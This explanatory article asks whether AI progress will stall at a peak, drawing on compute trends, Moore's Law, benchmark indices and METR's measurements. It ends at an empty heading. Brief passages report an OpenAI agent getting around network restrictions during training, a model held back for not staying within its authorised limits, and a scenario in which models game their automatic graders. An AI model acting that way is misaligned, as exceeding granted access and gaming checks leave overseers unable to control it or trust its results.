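# Will AI progress stall at a peak? Limits on computing and on the understanding of cognition

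## What does it mean to say that AI will reach a peak?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines for tasks that people do by thinking, such as translating, programming or proving theorems. AI systems have improved quickly since the early 2010s, and people who study them disagree about how long the improvement can last. Some writers expect AI to reach a "peak intelligence" and stay there. They argue that its progress has depended on exponential growth in computing power, which cannot go on forever, and that nobody understands human thought well enough to build a machine that equals or surpasses it.

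"Peak intelligence" is a loose label rather than an established theory, and researchers have no agreed measure of what would peak. Writers who apply the word "peak" to AI mean that progress will level off, though they do not all mean the same kind of levelling off. The word is a little misleading because it suggests a decline afterwards.

### Terms

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations; one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

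Training builds a model. A program processes a large body of data and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Inference is the use of the finished model, and each use requires compute. Since 2024 developers have used more compute for inference so that a model works through a problem in steps before answering.

Algorithmic efficiency, which describes how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, has risen fast. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

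A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. "Law" is too strong a word because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, these formulas describe regularities in past data and may not hold for larger models. The same caution applies to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

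### The argument, premise by premise

The computing half of the argument looks like this, with the evidence that bears on each premise:

1. AI improves because the computing available to it grows exponentially. This depends on how much past progress came from cheaper chips, and how much from larger budgets and better methods.
2. That growth will end. The evidence here is the state of chipmaking, the supply of money, electricity and data, and in the long run the limits that physics sets.
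3. Nothing else will take over as the driver. People who make the argument often leave this premise out, but the conclusion needs it. It stands or falls with the record of algorithmic efficiency, and with how much AI systems can contribute to AI research.
4. So AI will stop improving.

The cognition half has the same shape:

1. People can build only what they understand. The test is the history of engineering, and above all whether the AI systems that work today came out of a theory of the mind.
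2. Our understanding of human cognition is incomplete. Few neuroscientists would dispute this, so little turns on it.
3. It will stay incomplete in the respects that matter. This premise, too, usually goes unstated. A list of the things that people can do and AI still cannot is the nearest thing to evidence for it.
4. So AI can never pass a certain level, which most versions put at or below the human one.

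Either limit could stall AI progress without the other. Even if computing power grew forever, a machine might still lack the parts of cognition that nobody understands. And a complete theory of the mind would be of limited use to engineers who lacked the computing power to run it.

The computing argument is stronger than it first appears because it does not require computing to stop growing. Hobbs and colleagues report that each numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. If the largest training run instead grew each year by a fixed amount, equal to the size of today's run, the next hundredfold increase would take 99 years and the one after it 9,900. Progress that depends on multiplying compute would therefore slow soon after exponential growth ended. But the increases would still come, further and further apart, so the premises support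 a severe slowdown, and concluding that AI will stop advancing requires a further argument.

In the best version of the cognition argument, engineers can find things that work by accident, but they cannot deliberately give a machine an ability that nobody can specify, or check that the machine has it.

### Where the argument came from

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was rising exponentially. By the mid-1970s he put the doubling time at 24 months. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone to turn this observation about manufacturing into a forecast about minds.

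In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection. He then plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought in 49 machines across the twentieth century. That amount doubled every three years before 1950 and about every year by 2001. Extending the curve, he concluded that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049.

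Kurzweil accepted that Moore's Law would end by 2019, when the features of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. But he argued that integrated circuits, which Moore's Law describes, were only the fifth in a series of computing technologies, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each technology followed an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens, and each time another technology took over before overall growth could stop. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. The four earlier transitions are decent evidence that a fifth can happen, but they don't guarantee that it will happen on time or that growth will continue at the same rate.

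He was also more cautious about hardware than his critics tend to acknowledge. He wrote that enough computing was necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, because a machine would also need the right "software". He thought the most promising source of that software was the brain, which researchers would scan and copy. That plan depends heavily on how well researchers understand cognition, and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen was among those who replied that the brain was too complex for the timetable to be met.

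Richard Windsor, an analyst at Edison Investment Research, combined the two arguments in 2017, in a note that appeared in AIwire's *Artificial Super-Intelligence*. He named three problems that nobody was close to solving: training on much less data, carrying what a system learns in one task over to another, and getting AI to build its own models. He thought a slowdown in Moore's Law would be the larger obstacle. Forecasts that machines would overtake people by 2040 extrapolated from forty years of exponential growth, but he expected that growth to slow drastically once transistors shrank below about 5 nanometres, long before any replacement for silicon was ready. He concluded that superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than people, was too far off to worry about, but he did not argue that it was impossible.

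The phrase "peak AI" comes with a definition in an article of January 2019 by the computer engineer Eric Holloway, Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?*. His target was Kurzweil's idea that AI will improve itself without limit. Holloway reasoned in four steps:

- The basic techniques of AI have hardly changed in decades. The standard training method dates from the 1960s and 1970s, and the type of network then in wide use for images from the 1980s. Recent gains must therefore come mostly from faster processors and more data.
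- A theorem called the data processing inequality holds that no processing of a dataset can increase the information it contains about some other quantity. An AI system processes data, so it cannot add information. Only more data can do that.
- If data are plentiful, the bottleneck is the speed at which machines can process them, which depends on Moore's Law.
- Transistors cannot shrink forever. At some point processors stop improving, and AI either stops with them or runs into ever smaller returns.

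"Peak AI" is Holloway's name for the point at which further investment in improving AI no longer pays.

The theorem is sound, but it supports less than he claims. It applies to a fixed dataset, and a system that runs experiments or plays games against itself produces new data. It also ignores the work of extracting information from data. The product of two large prime numbers contains all the information needed to identify them, yet recovering them can take an enormous amount of calculation. Processing can therefore add no information in the theorem's sense and still be most of what makes the data useful. The article also leaves a gap between its definition of "peak AI" and its conclusion. He defines the peak in economic terms, so a cheaper chip or a better method could shift it, but he concludes that unlimited self-improvement is impossible.

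In a later version, which has circulated on internet forums, the peak should lie near the human level of knowledge, roughly that of one extremely able person who remembers everything humanity has ever written down. Its proponents argue that models learn mainly from what people have written. Once a model has absorbed all of that, new knowledge has to come from experiments, which take time and money however fast the machine reasons. They add that some things, like the weather a month from now, stay unpredictable for any reasoner. Critics of this version mostly agree that growth will flatten somewhere, but they consider the human level an arbitrary place for that to happen. They point out that people learn from far less text than current models do, so better learning methods must exist, and that electronic circuits run far faster than neurons.

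### Slowdown, plateau, ceiling

People who argued that AI would reach a peak meant quite different things. In a slowdown, progress continues at a lower rate. In a plateau, it stops for a time. A ceiling is a level that no one can ever pass. Windsor argued for a slowdown. Holloway's definition describes a plateau, but his conclusion describes a ceiling.

In the OECD's "Progress stalls" scenario for 2030, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce, the best AI systems are much like those of 2025. They quickly finish a range of tasks that take people hours, but they still make things up and need detailed prompting, context and review. They cannot reliably learn new skills or keep a line of thought through long, complex work. The historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

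Hobbs and colleagues give numbers for this scenario and the adjacent one, "Progress slows". The table shows the length of task that a leading system in mid-2030 would complete in more than half of attempts, measured by how long a human expert would take. For driving, it shows time on the road without human intervention.

| Task | Progress stalls | Progress slows |
|---|---|---|
| Answering PhD-level science questions | 1 day | more than 1 month |
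| Solving hard mathematics problems | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Writing software | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Driving | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Using a computer to reach a goal | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

These are rough extrapolations. For the stall, the paper assumes that task lengths double once from their 2025 level and then stop. For the slowdown, it assumes that each doubling takes 30% longer than before. Even so, the gap between the columns is large. On computer use, task lengths end up sixty times longer in the slowdown than in the stall. The stall is also easy to check, because a leading model that can complete software tasks much longer than four hours, at the same success rate, has exceeded that plateau.

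Using evidence up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues argue that progress could stall because larger models had already brought smaller gains than developers hoped, and because training models to reason may not carry over well from mathematics and code to other work. However, some new algorithms are likely to appear before 2030, and even disappointing returns from scaling would probably bring some improvement. Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities and claim only that a stall cannot be ruled out on the evidence. This is a weak claim, since they say the same of a scenario in which AI broadly surpasses people.

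Other forecasters define their slowest scenario differently. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has three trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, but none in which it stops. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank CFG, includes a "Plateau" in which models run short of data, learn to game the automatic checkers that grade them, and end up in useful but narrow jobs while investment in the United States stalls.

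Several of the causes in these stories are reversible. Investors who leave can return, and a missing breakthrough may come ten years late. A plateau with such a cause is therefore no reason to believe that AI progress has a ceiling.

### Where a ceiling could lie

A ceiling needs a cause that will not go away, and there is more than one candidate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of what happens when AI systems help to build better AI systems, lists six places where the climb could end:

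- Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would not know everything. It would need experiments to learn about the world, it could lose a game that was stacked against it, and chaotic systems might defeat its predictions.
- Intelligence per unit of resource. With the best possible hardware and algorithms, a civilisation still has only so much matter and energy. Our solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy.
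- The hardware paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, may fall far short of the best use of the same compute.
- Training data. Much of what people know never gets written down, and a very intelligent system could lack skills for which it had nothing to learn from.
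- The starting system. The first AI to take part in its own improvement may have flaws that stop the process before it meets any of the other limits.

Set against this list, the peak argument is narrower than it sounds. The case from Moore's Law concerns silicon, so its ceiling is a limit on that kind of hardware. The case from cognition concerns methods. If it works, it shows that the algorithms people can devise without a theory of the mind, or the systems they start from, will fall short. The forum version is mainly about training data. None of them shows that intelligence itself has a limit near the human level.

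The distinction matters because a limit on silicon or neural networks applies only as long as people keep using them. Kurzweil, for example, accepted that Moore's Law would run out. The claim that no machine can pass a certain level needs a different kind of support. Ord, however, thinks that runaway self-improvement could well stop far below the limits of intelligence itself, though people who write about it often assume it would end only at those limits. A system might have trouble managing its own growing size and complexity before it came close to an optimal design.

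He also distinguishes a limit on the level AI can reach from a limit on how fast it can rise. A cap on the amount gained each year would turn a steepening curve into a straight line, so progress would be slower but would continue indefinitely without reaching a peak.

### Why the early curve does not show the top

If AI does have a maximum, one might hope to see it coming in the data. The simplest S-curve, the logistic curve, shows why this is hard. Ord gives its equation:

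dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here A is the quantity that grows, k is its initial growth rate and K is the maximum. While A is small compared with K, the second term has little effect and A grows exponentially. As A approaches K, the second term cancels the first and growth stops.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1, doubles every year at first and has a maximum of 1,000. After t years it is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2⁻ᵗ). The table compares it with a quantity whose maximum is a million and with a pure exponential, which has no maximum.

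| Year | Maximum 1,000 | Maximum 1,000,000 | No maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 8 | 204 | 256 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 804 | 4,079 | 4,096 |
| 15 | 970 | 31,728 | 32,768 |

After five years the first curve is at about 31, against 32 for the pure exponential. That 3% gap is smaller than the error in almost any measurement of AI. After ten years the first curve is at about 506, against 1,024. The gap starts small because the growth rate falls below its starting value by the same percentage as the share of the maximum already reached, which is only 3% after five years. An observer with five years of data could not tell whether the maximum was a thousand or a million, or whether there was a maximum at all.

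So a long record of exponential growth is poor evidence that no limit exists. Nearly everyone accepts that there is a limit, but we can't infer from this how high it is. The height also affects the timing less than one might expect, since raising the maximum a thousandfold, from 1,000 to a million, delays the bend by only about ten years.

Even a visible bend in a progress curve may come from the measure used. A test score cannot exceed 100%, so it must flatten as systems get better, whatever is happening to their abilities. Ord compares two measures of the same improving machine, the percentage of answers it gets right and the average time it runs between mistakes. As the machine approaches perfect reliability on a set of tasks, the percentage levels off at 100 while the time between mistakes grows towards infinity. The same progress therefore looks like a peak on one graph and an explosion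 on the other, and neither graph shows how the machine would do on harder tasks.

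## Has AI progress shown signs of levelling off?

By late November 2026 none of the broad measures of AI ability had levelled off. One of the best known has risen faster since the spring of 2024 than it did before, and outside researchers who spent eleven weeks at a leading AI company concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as in the recent past. Scores on some individual tests have stopped rising, but only because AI systems now get nearly everything on them right. But most of this evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, so it doesn't rule out a plateau in work that is harder to grade.

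### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI systems. Each one is useful only for a short time, because it can't distinguish between weak models that all score near zero or strong models that all score near 100%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, addresses this by combining many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by the writer Benjamin Todd, puts the number of benchmarks at 37.

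Epoch assumes that every model has an ability C, and that every benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. A model's score on a benchmark should then be

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the formula gives a score of 50%. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared without a shared benchmark if other models connect them. GPT-4 and a model from 2026 may have no informative benchmark in common, but the models released between them have scores on both older and newer benchmarks.

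Epoch's scale, like a temperature scale, has arbitrary units. Epoch set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A ten-point gap is meaningful, but a 10% higher score doesn't mean a model is 10% more capable.

These are Epoch's scores for four OpenAI models, each of which set or matched the record when it came out:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
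| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, Epoch estimates that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That implies an earlier rate of a little under 8 points a year. Epoch's later estimate, with data to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5, which came out just under 13 months earlier, a rate of about 16 points a year. On this index, progress sped up in 2024 and has stayed at roughly the same rate since.

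A few dozen scattered points can appear to change slope by chance, so Epoch AI also ran a stricter check. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to each of four measures of capability, then compared how well each curve predicted data omitted from the fit. A curve that merely bends to pass through every known point tends to predict the omitted data poorly. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. If so, the acceleration may not continue, since a new method may raise the rate of progress only once.

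### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI systems against human working time. It first times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR built its original collection from three sets of tasks. The easiest set had 66 single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest had research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

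AI systems then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs, and the chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks of this kind that take a skilled person an hour. It doesn't mean that the model runs for an hour or can replace an employee for an hour.

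*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, put GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR gave only a lower bound, "at least 16 hours", for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In the OECD's "Progress stalls" scenario, leading systems are still at about four hours on software tasks in 2030, so AI had probably passed that plateau within months of the scenario's publication.

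METR's January data show a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, which is less than fourfold growth a year, and 89 days since 2024, which is about seventeenfold. Later estimates are around four months, or eightfold a year. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, found 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a month of progress at these rates.

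ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, with more attention to errors in the human times. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact, ignores those who failed, and uses an estimate where nobody succeeded. Counting the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how long horizons take to double. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong.

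The bigger problem is at the top of the scale, where METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks only go up to about that length. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need shorter tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve. Longer tasks would fix this, but Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that they are increasingly expensive to build and validate.

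So the chart could stop rising at 16 hours even if the models kept improving. METR was still working on this problem in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on publicly available models, concluded that abilities useful for AI research and development (R&D) were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

### Tests that run out

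AI systems took 14 months to go from solving few of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 to solving nearly all of them. The tier is the hardest part of a benchmark that Epoch commissioned from mathematicians, and it consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer be used to compare strong models.

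The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of problems across the whole benchmark. Faulty problems may have lowered the early models' scores, but they can't account for a rise of more than 90 points.

From now on, a graph of the best Tier 4 score will be flat, whatever happens to mathematical ability. The flattening also starts well before a test reaches 100%. Suppose a model's odds of answering correctly, meaning its right answers divided by its wrong ones, triple every year:

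| Year | Odds | Score | Gain over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 15 points |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 points |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15 points |
| 5 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 6.4 points |
| 6 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 2.4 points |

The model made the same relative improvement every year, although the scores alone suggest that progress surged in years 2 and 3 and collapsed by year 6. Epoch's formula for the ECI produces this pattern. If ability C rises linearly, the odds on every benchmark grow exponentially and each percentage score follows an S-curve.

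Ord gives a real example from chess. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Several papers have remarked that chess programs improve only linearly, which is roughly true of their Elo ratings. But if a program's rating rises by the same amount each year, its odds against a fixed opponent grow by the same factor each year, which is exponential growth. Ord doubts that either description is the correct one. He thinks overall measures of AI have the same problem, so the same progress could show increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another.

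This weakens any claim that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, including Epoch's, but it matters much less for whether AI has stopped improving. Changing the scale can stretch or shrink the gaps between models, but it can't change their order. If the newest models were no better than last year's, they would score no higher on any scale that ranks models correctly. A plateau is therefore easier to rule out than a slowdown, as long as at least one test is still hard enough for better models to score higher.

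### Pauses that look like plateaus

Progress charts usually place each model at its release date, so they also flatten when a company delays a release. OpenAI held back work repeatedly in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.) It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. In September an agent, an AI system that acts on its own through software tools, got around network restrictions during training, and OpenAI paused training and other tool-using work on its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised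 limits in internal tests.

None of these delays came from a shortage of chips or ideas. More could follow. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If the companies do slow down, the public record for 2027 could look much like a peak in AI progress.

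People inside the companies could tell a pause from a real plateau. During a pause, a developer either is holding back stronger models or has not run the training that would produce them. In a plateau, the training runs finish, but the new models are no better than the old ones. Outsiders need scores for unreleased models to tell the two apart.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR obtained such scores at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

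In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi reproduces METR's list of what it could see. The list includes benchmark results for internal models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute and headcount figures, the amount of code staff produced, and about 15 interviews.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing the other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

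If Anthropic's progress were slowing, the ratio would be below 1, and at a plateau it would be close to 0. The confidence interval is well above 1, but it reflects only the scatter of the data under one method of analysis, and the choice of method matters more. Bot Mutiny, a minor outlet, reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and that including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Even a ratio of 1.1 would mean that progress had accelerated very slightly rather than slowed.

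The estimate also depends on models the public can't use. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and adding newer, unreleased models raised the figure to 1.9. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. That would fit Epoch's index, on which the best public score has risen steadily since 2024. Public data is therefore enough to argue against a plateau, but the case for a recent acceleration relies on private data.

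METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. This counts against the simplest version of the computing argument, in which AI progress can speed up only if growth in compute does. But it does not show that Anthropic could do without more compute. Its training runs may have kept growing at their old pace, and that growth may have been essential.

METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly to assist human researchers. It stressed that this figure was very uncertain and thought other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because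 people gave them with little thought and because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, data and the compute available for experiments, and saw no evidence of any that would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. Some news coverage overstated this finding. KSL, for instance, reported that the researchers had found there were no bottlenecks. METR said it was not confident in its conclusion, and its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. A 12-month outlook also has little bearing on a limit that might arrive in 2030.

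Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify, but said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

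Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had an obvious interest in appearing to make fast progress. Two details make it less likely that METR simply passed on a flattering story. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. And in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the account Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration.

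The study still covers only one company, and the ratio of 1.9 depends on the period METR chose for comparison. If progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, as METR thinks possible, part of the apparent speed-up is a return to normal. Ord's point about scales also applies, since spacing the scores differently could give a larger or smaller ratio.

### Earlier announcements of a wall

People have announced the end of this progress before. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay in the magazine *Nautilus* called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. (Deep learning is the training of large neural networks.) Marcus argued that scaling laws might stop holding, as Moore's Law had, and that the measures which improved with size did not capture real comprehension. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI.

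GPT-4 came out a year later, and the best ECI score has since risen by about 41 points. The title was wrong as a forecast that deep learning was about to stall. Parts of the essay have held up better. Models still make things up, which was one of his main complaints, and developers eventually had to look beyond making models larger.

In November 2024 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that Orion, an unreleased OpenAI model, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some OpenAI employees doubted it was reliably better at coding. Other outlets soon reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. The reports about Orion seem to have been broadly accurate, and OpenAI released the model three months later as GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5.

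But the wider conclusion, that AI progress had stalled, proved wrong almost at once. In December 2024 OpenAI released the full version of o1, a reasoning model, and Epoch estimates that the faster trend had already begun that spring. Returns had weakened on one method, training ordinary language models on more text with more compute, and people who watched only that method wrongly concluded that the whole field was in trouble.

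GPT-5 disappointed many people when it was released in August 2025. They had expected a leap after waiting more than two years, and Marcus was among those who called it underwhelming. Epoch's numbers give this reaction some support. GPT-5 scored 7.7 points more than o1 had eight months earlier, a rate of 11 to 12 points a year, which is slightly below the trend. But comparing two models gives only a noisy estimate of a trend, and the lull did not last. METR's longest measured time horizon more than tripled over the next six months, from 214 minutes to about 12 hours, and the acceleration METR found at Anthropic began in October 2025, two months after GPT-5's release.

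These failed predictions are only modest evidence against the next claim that progress has levelled off. If growth follows an S-curve, there will be false alarms before it slows, and a forecaster who has been wrong three times may still be right the fourth. Their main lesson is that disappointment with a single model, or a single way of training models, has been a poor guide to what other methods would do in the following year.

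### Where a plateau could hide

The best remaining argument that AI progress is levelling off concerns work that benchmarks barely measure. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration at Anthropic might hold only for tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not for "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Benchmarks consist almost entirely of gradable tasks, because a test needs a way of marking the answers.

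Recent training has the same bias towards tasks that can be checked automatically. Ord points out that much of the latest progress came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the model learns from the result. This method works well for proofs and code but not for business strategies, which nobody can mark automatically and which may take years to show results. Ord thinks performance may level off on tasks where no such check exists. If it does, the standard charts would be slow to show it, because testers measure models on the same kind of task that developers train them on.

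Data from everyday work are scarcer and look less impressive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam found that the length of real research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. Because the length still grew, his figures support a wide gap between benchmarks and practice rather than a peak. They also fit Ord's warning that even a system with an infinite time horizon, which would never fail at the kinds of task in METR's collection, could still lack human skills that METR does not test.

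## Has Moore's Law ended, and how much did AI depend on it?

AI progress had not levelled off by late 2026, but the argument that limits on computing will stall it starts from the claim that Moore's Law is over. Whether that is true depends on which trend the name refers to. People use it for the number of transistors on a chip, the chip's speed, the energy each operation takes and the cost of each transistor. Until about 2005 all four improved together, so there was little reason to tell them apart. Since then clock speeds have barely increased and transistors have stopped getting cheaper, while transistor counts and energy efficiency have kept improving. The recent growth of AI depended on these trends less than people who make the argument assume, because most of it came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer.

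In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted that circuits would grow more complex and that the cost of each component would fall as they did. According to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he plotted the few data points he had, up to a circuit with 50 to 60 components, and found that complexity had doubled every year. He extended the line by ten years, which gives ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase.

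### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and needed less power. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. A transistor is a switch, and a voltage on one part of it, the gate, turns a current on or off. The energy of each switch is roughly

E = CV²

where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the gate holds per volt. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor k and lower the voltage by the same factor. C falls by k and V² by k², so each switch takes k³ times less energy. The transistor also switches k times faster, so its power, which is energy per switch times switches per second, falls by k². But k² times as many transistors now fit into the same area, so the chip gives off exactly as much heat as before. With k = 1.4, one generation doubles the number of transistors, makes them 40%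 faster and adds no heat.

This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and the leakage rises as its threshold voltage, the level at which it turns on, falls. At room temperature, each 60-millivolt drop in the threshold can increase the leakage up to tenfold, so a 0.3-volt drop could increase it by a factor of up to 100,000. Current also leaked through the insulation under the gate, which by then was only about five atoms thick, thin enough for electrons to tunnel through.

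If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking a transistor cuts the energy per switch only by a factor of k. Twice as many transistors then give off 40% more heat at the old speed, or twice as much if the speed rises too. Cooling could not keep up, so manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds. They have been flat since 2004, according to the magazine Asterisk. Intel's fastest desktop processor that year ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, runs at just under 2 billion.

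Manufacturers put the extra transistors into processors that work in parallel. This did little for ordinary programs, in which each step has to wait for the one before, but it suited neural networks well. Training a network consists mainly of multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers), and a chip can calculate each entry of the result independently. AI therefore lost much less from the end of Dennard scaling than most other uses of computers did.

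Energy per operation kept falling, though more slowly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives two inconsistent figures for the energy efficiency of leading chips: a gain of 40% a year, which would double efficiency in about two years, and a doubling time of 2.7 years. According to the same overview, Nvidia's B200 (2024) does three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020). That works out at 32% a year, closer to the slower figure. Ideal Dennard scaling, with a new generation every two years, would have given about 66% a year.

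### How dense and how expensive transistors are now

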